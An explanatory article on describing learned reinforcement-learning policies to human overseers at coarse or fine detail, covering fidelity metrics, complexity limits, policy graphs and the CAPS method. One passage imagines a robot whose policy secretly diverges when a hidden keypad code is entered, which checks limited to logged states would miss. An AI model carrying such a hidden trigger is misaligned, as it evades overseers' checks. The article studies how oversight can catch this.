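# Explaining learned policies to overseers at adjustable levels of detail

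## What an overseer needs from a description of a learned policy

A learned policy is a rule, acquired through training rather than written by a programmer, that a system uses to choose an action in each situation. A neural network that plays a video game has one, and so does a language-model agent that edits files and runs commands on someone's computer. Overseers, the people who must predict, check, approve or stop what such a system does, can rarely read the rule itself because it is encoded in millions or billions of numerical weights. They work from descriptions, such as a graph of typical behavior, a few if-then rules, a text summary of a run, a set of named concepts, or a circuit diagram of part of the network. Research on adjustable explanation studies how to build several descriptions of one policy, from coarse to fine, and how an overseer can move between them.

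### Policies and Markov decision processes

The standard mathematical setting for a policy is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines it by four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function that scores the immediate result of an action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, assigns to each state an action or a probability distribution over actions. Training adjusts π to increase the total reward it collects over time.

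One example is a robot that carries parcels from a store room to a desk. The short route goes through a door and takes two moves. The long route goes over a ramp and along a hall and takes three. The door is either open or locked throughout a run. The battery is either full or low, and its level changes only if the robot charges in the store room. Four positions, two door conditions and two battery conditions make sixteen states, and there are two endings, in which the parcel arrives or the robot stalls. The robot loses 1 point for each move and 2 for charging, and gains 10 for delivery. The only random outcome is on the ramp, where a robot with a low battery stalls one time in five. If it stalls, it loses 20 points instead of the usual 1 and the run ends.

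Suppose that low batteries were rare in training and that the learned policy came out as follows: take the door if it is open, take the ramp if it is locked, never charge. A value function measures how good this is. The state value V(s) is the total reward to expect from state s onward under the policy, and the action value Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the robot first takes action a and follows the policy afterward. In the store room the values are these:

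| Door | Battery | Policy's action | Value | Best other action | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | full | door | 8 | ramp | 7 |
| open | low | door | 8 | charge | 6 |
| locked | full | ramp | 7 | charge, or try the door | 5 |
| locked | low | ramp | 1.4 | charge | 5 |

The policy's only defect is in the last row. The robot loses 1 point reaching the ramp, then has an 80% chance of gaining 8 points and a 20% chance of losing 20. The average gain from the ramp is 2.4 points, which leaves 1.4 in total. Charging first would have earned 5 points.

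A language-model agent is a policy in the same sense, with some adjustments. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) models it with a partially observable process, in which the agent receives observations, such as a web page or an error message, but never the full state of the world. Its actions include plain text, which does not change the world, and tool calls, which fetch information or change something. One action may also stand for a sequence of smaller ones. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the history of observations and actions as the state and counts an entire tool call as one action, though the model produces it token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The mathematics does not require that choice, so whoever makes it has picked a level of detail before any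 explaining begins. The larger difference from the robot is size, since long histories almost never repeat and the table would be too large to print.

### The overseer's tasks

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening when judgment, set criteria or the law require it. The EU's AI Act requires something similar for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The high-risk rules apply from December 2027, and from August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, as updated in October 2026.

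Legal duties of this kind leave open what the overseer should actually be looking at. That depends on the task, as the robot shows.

To predict the robot's next action from the store room, an overseer needs two rules: the robot takes the door if it is open, and the ramp if the door is locked. These rules match the policy in all four store-room states. Mentioning the battery would slow the reader down without improving the prediction, because the policy doesn't use it.

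An overseer needs different information to find an error in finished work. Four in five low-battery trips over the ramp still reach the desk, so a delivered parcel is poor evidence that the robot chose well. She needs the record of that run, including the battery reading, and a foil to compare it with (the alternative she would have expected, here charging first).

An overseer with a stop button needs the same battery reading before the robot reaches the ramp, and little else. The full table of sixteen states would be correct, but the overseer would have only seconds to act, which is too little time to use it.

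Approving the robot for deployment requires the most information. The overseer needs to know what the policy does in every state, including rare ones, what each action leads to, and how often each state occurs. The two-line rule is misleading here because it reproduces the policy's choices exactly but omits that one of them ends in a stall one time in five.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sort prediction tasks by time scale. In their example, a trained agent controls a soldier in a grid world with farmers and skeletons. The soldier's next action is a step north, its sub-goal is to cross the nearest bridge, and its goal is to prioritize protecting a villager over killing skeletons. A person could predict the step correctly and still be wrong about the goal. Gyevnar and Towers doubt that predicting the next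 action is very useful in practice when an agent takes hundreds or thousands of actions. Predicting sub-goals is more useful, but nobody has an objective way to establish an agent's "true" sub-goal, so researchers may have to label sub-goals by hand.

Human-factors research offers a comparable scheme, situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is there, comprehends what it means, and projects what will happen next. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) matched perception with explanations of the current state of the world, comprehension with explanations of the agent's current decision-making, and projection with explanations of whatever lets the user predict future behavior. The overseer at the robot's stop button needs all three, but only about the battery and the ramp.

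For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents and found four forms of oversight work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. The developers rarely watched the agent run. They relied on review, during which several treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. Used this way, the plan is a coarse description that nobody has checked against the agent's actions. Twelve of the 17 worked at one company and most delegated small tasks, so the finding may not apply to agents that run for hours. For those agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve each action, and it recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and reversible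 the action is.

### Merging and splitting

An abstraction is a mapping that merges many detailed elements into fewer coarse ones. For states one can write it φ, and two states s and s′ fall together when φ(s) = φ(s′). *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022)

 gives the aim as shrinking the state space by grouping similar states, without changing anything important about the problem.

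Merging full and low battery cuts the robot's sixteen states to eight. The merged ramp state then needs a stall probability, which is usually a weighted average over the states inside it. If one locked-door run in ten starts with a low battery, this average is 2%. In a cold month when half of them do, it is 10%, although neither the robot nor its policy has changed. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that one grouping of states is compatible with many coarse processes, depending on the weights, and that grouping loses fidelity to the original. Refinement reverses the merge. Splitting the ramp state by battery replaces the 2% with two figures, 0% for full and 20% for low, and the overseer can split the ramp state alone and leave the rest of the map coarse.

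A description can coarsen four things, including states and time steps. For example, "took the long route" coarsens time steps by merging three moves into one. Some policies have this structure built in. In the hierarchical policies that Saulières surveys, a high-level policy chooses among low-level policies, each trained for a sub-task, and an overseer can read the high-level policy without reading the low-level ones.

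The vocabulary of a description is a separate choice. The robot's sensors might output a voltage and a grid of pixels, but a person would rather read "battery low" and "door locked". These concepts lose information wherever they are less precise than the measurements. Finally, a description can group the policy's internal components. The robot's network may contain hundreds of units that respond to the door, and an analyst can draw them as a single box labeled "door detector".

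A designer can set these four separately. For example, the description "Delivered over the ramp, battery at 11.2 volts" is coarse in time and fine in vocabulary, and it contains nothing about the network.

### Whole policies, single decisions and inner workings

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the whole policy and a local one covers a particular decision, a division that *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) also uses. Scope is separate from level of detail. "It took the ramp because the door was locked" is local and very coarse, while the sixteen-state table is global and as fine as the example allows. Saulières adds an intermediate scope, a particular sequence of interactions with the environment, which is what anyone checking a finished run needs explained.

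The other division is between behavior and internal computation. Some methods treat the policy as a black box and describe only what it does, often by fitting a simpler model that imitates it. Others examine the network's internals and so depend on the particular network. Two robots could have identical records even though one responds to the door's lock and the other to the clock, because during training the door was locked every evening and at no other time. No description of their recorded behavior can distinguish them, but they will behave differently the first time someone locks the door at noon. An account of the computation could reveal the second robot's reliance on the clock in advance, but not how often the ramp causes a stall, which depends on the ramp and the battery.

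### One level or several

Two questions recur in the research. The first is whether overseers should be able to change a description's level of detail or a designer should fix it for them. The second is how much fidelity is worth giving up for comprehensibility. Fidelity is agreement with what the policy does, or with how it computes, and comprehensibility is how easily and quickly a person can use the description for a stated task.

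One argument for a fixed level of detail is that people have limited attention. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, warn that a person who receives too much information may process only part of it, or none. A designer who knows the task can choose a grouping once, test it on people and give it to everyone, so that two inspectors judge the same evidence. Even *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2020), which favors interactive explanations, cautions that users could lose trust if the explanation of one event can change over time. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, found that interactive explanations had mixed effects on understanding, and some evidence that they can reinforce people's biases while improving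 performance little. Overseers also have to suspect that something is missing before they zoom in, and nothing in the robot's explanation, "door locked, take the ramp", would lead anyone to ask about the battery.

However, no single description of the robot served all four tasks. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) describes the same tension, in which detailed explanations inform users better but require more effort from them, and notes that some systems respond by offering several levels of detail. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) proposes starting with a simple explanation and letting the user decide when to ask for more. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) adds that users may ask about only some cases, as when a user of a medical model cares only about women over 50.

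The case for adjustable detail is stronger for agents, because every fixed level seems to fail somewhere. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a low-level call, while an operator who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) concludes that interfaces must summarize goals, current state, recent actions and pending decisions at levels people can assess quickly. The level of detail also seems to affect how people respond. Users of the coding agent Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This gap doesn't prove that people review plans better, since plans may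 simply give them more to disagree with. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed already moves between levels by habit, reading the overall change to the code, then the key areas, then the smaller things.

Much of the disagreement goes away once the task is specified. For one repeated decision under time pressure, a tested fixed display is hard to beat, and a battery light is best for the overseer at the stop button. Approval and fault investigation raise questions that no designer can list in advance, so the ability to ask for more detail seems nearly indispensable for those tasks. It is still disputed whether a coarse description gives overseers enough warning to look in the right place. An overseer who reads "Stalls on 2% of ramp trips" has a reason to ask which 2%, whereas the two-line rule is shorter and accurate but doesn't prompt any further question.

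The same example shows why it is hard to decide how much fidelity a description can lose. If one run in ten starts with a low battery, the description "when the door is locked, the robot delivers over the ramp" is correct for 98 of every 100 locked-door runs. That is accurate enough for planning the day's deliveries, but an overseer deciding whether to let the robot onto the ramp at all mostly needs to know about the other two runs.

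## Measuring fidelity and comprehensibility, and the trade between them

Whether a description that is right about 98 runs in 100 is good enough depends on which runs the overseer counts and how serious the errors about the other two are. Researchers have turned both choices into formulas, most of which treat the description as a second policy π̂, where π̂(s) is the action that a careful reader of the description would predict in state s. Fidelity is then a measure of how closely π̂ matches the learned policy π.

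### Fidelity

The simplest comparison is average action agreement on visited states:

A = Σ d(s) · 1[π̂(s) = π(s)]

The sum runs over all states, d(s) is the share of time the policy spends in s, and the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and Tan, 2023) reports this average for simple models, such as decision trees, trained to imitate a network playing the strategy game StarCraft II. On a map where the network commands eight marines, five imitators agreed with it in 76.5% to 79.1% of states. When the imitators played the game themselves, their win rates ranged from 0.7% to 78.8%, even though the best and worst players differed in agreement by less than half a percentage point.

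Some of that gap probably depends on which states the mismatches occurred in, since a wrong move can be harmless or fatal. Another cause may be that d(s) covers the states the network visits, while an imitator that makes one early mistake can reach states the network never visits. This second problem matters less to an overseer who only wants to predict the network, because the network is still choosing the moves.

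Worst-case agreement replaces the average with a minimum:

W = min 1[π̂(s) = π(s)], over all states s

With discrete actions this measure is very blunt, since a single mismatch brings W to zero. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses a graded version, the largest distance between the two outputs on any input, which makes more sense for something like a steering angle. A limit on the worst error also limits the average error, but the reverse doesn't hold. However, the worst case counts an impossible state as much as a common one. It is also hard to establish, because tests can't rule out a mismatch unless they cover every state.

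Agreement within a region R, such as all the states in which the robot's battery is low, lies between the two. A_R is the share of visits to R on which π̂ and π match. The overall average is the sum of the A_R values, each weighted by its region's share of visits. A description that is wrong in every state of a region with 1% of the visits therefore loses only one percentage point of average agreement. The drawbacks are that somebody has to pick R and that rare regions supply little data. A description that is wrong a quarter of the time in a region will still pass ten checks in a row there about once in eighteen attempts.

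None of these measures looks at consequences. For a description that also predicts how well things will go, one can compare its predicted value V̂(s) with the true value V(s):

E = Σ d(s) · |V̂(s) − V(s)|

A description of the same robot could merge full and low battery. If one locked-door run in ten starts with a low battery, the merged description predicts 6.44 points from the store room with the door locked. The true values are 7 with a full battery and 1.4 with a low one, so the prediction is off by 0.56 in the common case and 5.04 in the rare one. Action agreement is still perfect, because the robot takes the ramp at either battery level.

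A related measure is the reward that a wrong action would lose. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) define the loss in a state as V(s) − Q(s, π̂(s)), the state value minus the action value of the imitator's choice. They prove that this loss, averaged over the states the imitator visits and multiplied by the number of steps, equals the total reward the imitator loses. They also construct a task of T steps, worth T points to the original policy, in which mismatch rate and lost reward rank two imitators in opposite orders. One imitator mismatches the original policy on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero as T grows, but earns nothing. The other mismatches on a fixed share of steps regardless of T, but loses less than one point.

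Bastani and colleagues wanted good controllers that a computer could verify, and they assumed the original policy's action was the best one. An overseer can't assume that. Suppose a description says the robot charges when the battery is low and the door is locked, but the robot actually takes the ramp. The loss is the ramp's value minus that of charging, 1.4 − 5 = −3.6. An accurate description would have a loss of 0, so the false one scores better even though it leaves out the robot's one defect. Taking the absolute value fixes the formula for oversight.

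All of these measures concern behavior. Measuring whether a description matches how a network computes requires experiments on the network's internals. In interchange interventions, for example, researchers copy internal activity from one run into another and check whether the output changes as the description predicts.

### Comprehensibility

Size is the easiest property to measure because one can count the regions in a map, the nodes in a tree, or the rules in a list. To compare descriptions of different kinds, one can measure their description lengths in bits. Rao estimates that a decision tree with n nodes takes on the order of n log n bits.

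How much of an explanation a person must read depends on her question. Bastani and colleagues extracted decision trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes that play Atari Pong perfectly, using a symbolic version of the game's state. In a balanced tree of that size, finding the next action means following a single path of about nine tests, but finding out whether the paddle ever moves away from an approaching ball may mean inspecting every leaf. Size also doesn't measure whether the reader understands the terms. "Battery below 11 volts" and "unit 4,117 above 0.3" are about equally long, but only the first means anything to a warehouse manager.

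Reading time is closer to what an overseer actually pays. It varies from person to person, and it depends on when the reader decides she has finished, so someone who skims and misunderstands will post an excellent time. An experimenter therefore needs a test of what the reader learned, and the usual one is simulatability, whether a person can predict the policy from the description:

S = the share of test states in which the person, with the description in hand, predicts π(s)

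Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) distinguish two tasks in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*. In forward simulation, a person predicts the system's decision, and in counterfactual simulation, they predict how the decision would change if the input changed. Counterfactual simulation is harder and closer to what an overseer needs when conditions shift.

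Simulatability mixes fidelity with comprehension. If a reader applies a description correctly in 95% of states, and the description matches the policy in 95%, her predictions will be right in at least 90%. A poor score alone isn't enough to tell whether the reader misunderstood the description or the description was wrong. Comparing her answers with both the description (π̂) and the policy (π) separates these two sources of error.

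The score also needs a baseline. If the robot's door is open on 95 days in 100, a visitor who has read nothing and always guesses "door" is right 95% of the time. Even a perfect score may cover very little of the robot's behavior. Someone who read only its two store-room rules would get a perfect score and still not know about the stall on the ramp.

### Why a short description must be wrong somewhere

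There are too many possible policies for each to have a short, exact description. Ten yes-or-no sensors give 1,024 possible states, and a choice between two actions in each state gives 2^1024 possible policies. Fewer than 2^101 descriptions are 100 bits or shorter, so under any description scheme, nearly all policies have no exact description that short.

This leaves open whether a particular policy is an exception. Rao's complexity gap theorem applies to a single system. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function, written K(f) for the system f and K(g) for its explanation g. Under the theorem, if K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the choice of reference computer, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x.

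To prove this, suppose g were that much simpler and still matched f on every input. Then f and g would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) could therefore be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem assumes that the system is a deterministic function, that the explanation is also a function with an output for every input, and that simplicity means having a short program. It is true under those assumptions, but it is close to a restatement of the definition of K and establishes less about practical cases than its name might suggest.

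A large network can have a small K. The robot's network might contain a million weights and still compute only the two store-room rules, in which case those rules describe its choices there exactly. No general procedure can calculate K, so an analyst usually can't tell how much of a network's size reflects complicated behavior.

The theorem also guarantees only one mismatch, and doesn't locate it. Imagine a robot that follows the two rules except when someone types a particular thousand-digit code into the door's keypad. The two rules are much simpler than this policy and differ from it on that one input. If nobody ever types the code, they agree with it on every visited state. Rao also asserts that the average error of a simpler explanation must be greater than zero, but that fails here, because the average gives no weight to states that never occur. (An overseer worried about sabotage would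 care about the code a great deal, which is an argument for checking more than the states in the log.)

Rao then argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret, and negligible error. This follows from the gap theorem if "error" means the error on the worst single input, but not if it means average error, since one mismatch among a billion inputs may well be negligible. Rao also has a more hopeful result for functions that change smoothly. The length of description needed for a given average accuracy depends on the region the data occupy. If inputs with 1,000 measurements lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent that governs the length is ten rather than 1,000.

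*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) accounts for randomness in the system's outputs and for how well the system performs, both of which the gap theorem leaves out. Its inequality applies to completely faithful explanations, meaning those from which a fixed program could compute the system's output probabilities to any precision. The length of such an explanation plus the system's average log loss on the correct output (the logarithm of its perplexity, a standard score for language models) can't be less, up to small terms, than the average complexity of the correct output given the input. So in a complex environment, a system that performs well can't have a short, completely faithful explanation.

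That floor can be low, however. The complexity of a correct output is never much greater than its length, so the inequality can't force an explanation to be much longer than an average output. An image generator's output may be a great many bits long, but a policy that picks one of four moves outputs only two bits at a time, so the floor is close to zero unless a whole run is treated as a single output. Suzuki and Wang take their result as a reason to explain only the parts of a system's behavior that matter for the application, which is sensible advice with or without the theorem.

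Another option is to change the policy instead of the explanation. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) studies algorithms that train a decision tree directly on a mixture of reward and interpretability, rather than training it to imitate a neural network. Because the tree is both the policy and its explanation, fidelity is perfect, but keeping the tree simple may lower its reward.

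### Choosing a level

When some error is acceptable, the designer has to decide where it should fall. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, judge an explanation by how much it improves decisions on a stated task. They find that an ideal decision-maker who already has all the features of a case gains nothing from an explanation computed from those features and the model's prediction, because it contains no new information. In the same way, an overseer with unlimited time and the policy's full state-by-state table would have no use for a five-region summary of it. Coarse descriptions are worth making only because reading takes time and effort, so the formula for choosing among them should account for both.

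Guo and colleagues also suggest checking, before building anything, how much better the best achievable performance is with all the case information than with none. In their example of deciding whether to perform a biopsy, the difference was about 0.12 on their scale, or roughly a quarter of the no-information score. If the difference had been near zero, no explanation could have helped much, however faithful.

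For a policy, the choice of level can take this form:

choose the description D that minimizes L(D) + λ · T(D), where L(D) = Σ w(s) · 1[π̂(s) ≠ π(s)]

The sum runs over the visited states, w(s) is the harm a wrong prediction does in state s, T(D) is the reading time in seconds, and λ is the weight on each second, in the same units as the harm. CAPS, a method for grouping a policy's states, uses its own scoring rule to compare groupings.

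In a constructed example of the formula, a policy visits 10,000 states, of which 100 are hazardous. A wrong prediction adds 1 to the loss in an ordinary state and 50 in a hazardous one, and each region of a description takes 20 seconds to read. A 5-region description agrees with the policy on 9,500 states, including only 20 hazardous ones. Its 500 mismatches are 420 ordinary and 80 hazardous states, so its loss is 420 + 80 × 50 = 4,420. A 60-region description agrees on 9,800 states, including 90 hazardous ones, for a loss of 190 + 10 × 50 = 690. A third candidate uses the 5-region description everywhere except in the hazardous part, where it adds six regions and matches the 60-region description.

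| Description | Average agreement | Hazardous states right | Loss | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 regions | 95.0% | 20 of 100 | 4,420 | 100 s |
| 11 regions, hazardous part refined | 95.7% | 90 of 100 | 920 | 220 s |
| 60 regions | 98.0% | 90 of 100 | 690 | 1,200 s |

The 11-region description removes 3,500 of the 4,420 units of loss for two more minutes of reading, or about 29 units a second. Average agreement understates this improvement, rising by only 0.7 of a percentage point. Using 60 regions removes another 230 units but takes over sixteen minutes more, which is less than a quarter of a unit a second. The 11-region description is therefore the best of the three if λ, the weight on reading time, is between roughly 0.24 and 29 units of loss a second. An overseer needs only a rough estimate of λ to tell whether it falls in that range.

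The average doesn't show how the mismatches are distributed. A description with 95% agreement could have all 500 of its mismatches in ordinary states, for a loss of 500, or it could be wrong in every hazardous state and in 400 ordinary ones, for a loss of 5,400. Spot checks won't reliably reveal the difference either. An overseer who tests the 5-region description on 100 states picked at random should expect about five mismatches, but there is a 45% chance that none of them will be in hazardous states, in which case she may reasonably conclude that the errors are minor.

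The weights can also change the ranking of some pairs of descriptions, but not all. If a hazardous mismatch had a weight of 500 instead of 50, the 11-region description would beat the 5-region one by 35,000 units. The gap between the 11-region and 60-region descriptions would stay at 230, because they produce the same number of hazardous mismatches.

The result for 11 regions holds only if somebody knows where the hazard is. Suppose that the designer refines the right part of the map with probability p, that the six extra regions achieve nothing if she is wrong, and that each second of reading counts as a loss of one unit. Refinement then beats the coarse description if p is above about 3%, but it beats the 60-region description only if p is above 79%. A designer with a vague hunch should still refine something, but if she has time for a full reading, she needs to be fairly confident before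 she skips it.

One way to find such states is to look for large gaps between the value of the policy's action and that of the worst alternative. Bastani and colleagues use this gap to decide which states their decision trees should get right. The gap depends on value estimates, which may be poor in states that were rare in training, as low-battery states were for the robot.

The assumption of 20 seconds a region favors the long description, because an overseer's attention may flag during the twenty minutes it takes to read sixty regions. If she has only five minutes, she will get through fifteen. Unless the hazardous regions come first, she may then know less of what she needs than a reader of the 11-region version, who would finish with time to spare.

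### Correctness before simplicity

Many researchers would still put correctness first. *Simplicity isn't as simple as you think*, a 2025 workshop paper, observes that the literature consistently favors explanations that match the model over explanations that are easy to use. This preference becomes absurd if any gain in fidelity is taken to outweigh any saving in time. The best explanation in the example would then be the most faithful one, a table of all 10,000 states, which would take more than 55 hours to read at 20 seconds an entry.

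The rule suits some tasks better than others. Nofshin and colleagues contrast two people who deal with a bank's loan model. A compliance officer checking whether the model used an illegal attribute such as gender needs an accurate explanation that includes every detail, however small. A rejected applicant who wants to know what to change may prefer to see only the most influential factors.

They tested such differences first with simulated users and then with real ones. Faithfulness mattered for detecting a forbidden feature and for predicting the model's decision. For "what if" questions, the important property was robustness, which roughly means that similar cases get similar explanations. The simulations also predicted that the value of leaving details out would depend on how much effort a reader could spend, and the study with real users supported this. The explanations were importance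 weights for single decisions, and results might differ for maps of whole policies. Still, these findings are hard to reconcile with always ranking correctness above simplicity.

Sarkar, in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022), goes further and argues that models can be useful even when both the model and its explanation are incorrect. That is surely true of models, but an overseer wants to know when to stop the system, not whether it is useful overall. An incorrect explanation may lead her to stop it at the wrong time.

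Simple explanations can also mislead. *Simplicity isn't as simple as you think* found in experiments that a method can produce a simple explanation for a case that people find complex to label. A reader who takes a short explanation as a sign of an easy case will therefore give some hard cases too little scrutiny.

A more defensible form of the rule separates false statements from missing ones. "When the door is locked, the robot delivers over the ramp" is false for 2 runs in 100. Adding "except for about 2 runs in 100, when it stalls" makes it true, even though the reader still doesn't know which two. The 11-region description could likewise carry a note that it is wrong about 420 of the 9,900 states outside the hazardous part. Such notes add perhaps half a minute of reading, whereas removing 230 of those 420 mismatches means reading another 49 regions.

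## Grouping a policy's states into coarse and fine maps

The examples above took a description's regions as given, but a person or an algorithm has to draw them. The result is usually a graph with one node for each group of states and an arrow wherever the policy can move the system from one group to another. The graph can have five nodes and show only the general course of the policy's behavior, or several hundred and show each step in detail. The rule for putting two states in the same node mostly determines what an overseer can learn from the graph.

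### Abstracted policy graphs

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, build the graph from a policy, its value function and a set of recorded transitions (a state, the action taken there, and the state that followed). All three are usually available after training. The transitions can come from earlier versions of the policy, because the algorithm discards any in which the finished policy would have acted differently.

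The algorithm begins by grouping states by action. Within each group it then calculates how much each yes-or-no feature, such as "battery low", matters to the value:

importance = |q₁ − q₀| · √(p₁ · p₀)

Here q₁ and q₀ are the average values of the group's states with and without the feature, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of the group's records with and without it. The algorithm finds the feature with the highest importance in any group, splits that group on it, recalculates, and repeats until no feature's importance in any group exceeds a threshold ε. A higher threshold gives a coarser map.

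The parcel robot's store-room states fall into a "door" group and a "ramp" group. Every state in the door group is worth 8 points, so the algorithm doesn't split it. States in the ramp group are worth 7 points with a full battery and 1.4 with a low one. If one locked-door run in ten starts with a low battery, the importance of the battery is 5.6 × √(0.9 × 0.1), or 1.68. Topin and Veloso suggest setting ε to the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions, which is 1 point in the store room. Because 1.68 is greater than 1, the algorithm splits the ramp group, and the battery appears on the map.

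Grouping states by value alone would work poorly. The state where the robot is in the store room with the door open is worth 8 points, and so is the state where it is already on the ramp with a full battery, but no overseer would want them in one node. Sorting by action first keeps these two states apart.

The arrows come from counting recorded transitions. If 1,000 transitions start in one group and 980 of them end in another, the arrow from the first to the second gets a probability of 98%. An overseer can multiply these probabilities along a path to forecast several steps, but only by assuming that the next group depends only on the current one. Merging states tends to make this assumption false. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) divides a grid world into three blocks, and the chance of leaving the middle block by a particular side depends on where the agent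 entered. The paper therefore lets the probabilities depend on the previous block as well as the current one, which improves the forecasts but makes the map harder to draw.

A reader can use the finished graph to find the policy's usual routes, check for loops, and see which features make no difference in a given node. Topin and Veloso tested their graphs on an artificial manufacturing task in which some items require others as ingredients. In one small instance, a node contained exactly the states with items 2 and 3 in stock, and the policy's action there was to make item 1. A supervisor could check that action against the recipe for item 1, which requires items 2 and 3.

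With 15 items, the task has 32,768 states. A graph built from a tenth of the non-terminal states correctly classified features as important or unimportant over 93% of the time, and one built from 80% of them did so 98.7% of the time. Predictions of later actions were consistently correct when production was deterministic, but when it was random they became gradually less accurate for actions further in the future. The graphs also stayed small, with the number of nodes growing more slowly than the number of items as the task grew from 32 states to over a billion.

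These results are encouraging, but the task suits the method unusually well. Its states are made up entirely of yes-or-no features that match the recipes, and the policies came from an exact calculation, not a neural network. The paper also reports no test of the maps with human readers, who would have seen nodes labeled with numbers.

### CAPS and its tree of levels

CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries) adds node names and a series of levels. In *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) first record fewer than 500 time steps of the policy, noting the state, action, estimated value and next state at each. They also ask the user for predicates, simple statements about a state such as "the car is moving fast".

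A clustering algorithm called CLTree then groups the records. It scatters artificial points evenly among the real ones and trains a decision tree to tell the two apart. Branches with mostly real points cover the regions the policy visits often, and these regions become the groups. Because the coordinates include the action and the value, states that look alike but lead to different behavior tend to fall into different groups.

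The tree also supplies the levels. Cutting it near the root gives a few large groups, and cutting it lower down splits them into smaller ones, so every fine group lies inside one coarse group. The user can choose the height. For users who would rather not, CAPS picks the height with the lowest score:

score = value error + average action entropy + κ · number of groups

To compute the value error, CAPS takes the average value of a group's states, subtracts the value predicted by following the arrows out of the group, squares the difference and averages over all groups. Action entropy measures how mixed the actions in a group are. It is zero if the policy takes the same action throughout the group and one bit if it divides evenly between two actions. The designer sets κ, the penalty for each extra node. In Liu and colleagues' plots, both error terms fall as the graph grows, and the chosen height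 is roughly where further accuracy stops being worth the extra nodes.

Finally, CAPS labels each node with the predicates that are true in more than a set share, β, of the node's states. An older method required a predicate to be true in all of them, and it produced no label for one group of states in a pole-balancing task. CAPS labels a comparable group with the pole standing up, the cart moving left or right, and the cart on the left or in the middle. This label is accurate, but "moving left or right" gives the reader very little information.

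To avoid contradictions, the user marks which predicates exclude each other, and CAPS joins those with "or". It joins other pairs with "and" if they are strongly correlated and with "or" if they aren't. The labels don't affect the grouping, so a badly chosen predicate can't reduce the graph's fidelity. But it also means the groups may not match anything people have a word for.

Liu and colleagues' main example is Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car at the bottom of a valley has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. Its engine is too weak for it to drive straight up. The graph starts at a node for the bottom of the valley, where the policy alternates between accelerating left, accelerating right and coasting to build up speed. At a later node, labeled high up on the left slope and moving left slowly, the policy stops accelerating, and momentum carries the car down, across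 and up to the flag.

Each node also shows the expected number of steps remaining (47 for the node high on the left slope) and the probability of failure (0%). The failure probabilities come from a separate network trained on about 100,000 samples and are averaged over each node.

In a fidelity test on about 2,000 time steps from each of five tasks, CAPS matched or beat two earlier graph methods on four tasks. The exception was a small grid task in which Topin and Veloso's method could memorize the right action for each state.

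### The first CAPS user study

Liu and colleagues then tested the Mountain Car graph on 163 crowd workers. Each saw one of three still frames, with the car on the left, on the right or at the bottom, and some also saw a graph. Those with a graph picked the node they thought matched the frame, then learned the correct one. Finally, the researchers asked all the workers what the car would do next.

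| Graph shown | Workers | Right node | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues (2016) | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The main result is 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method in the paper's abstract and conclusion, but 70% and 16% in its results table. The table is more reliable because its percentages match the counts given with them. CAPS leads by a wide margin in both versions.

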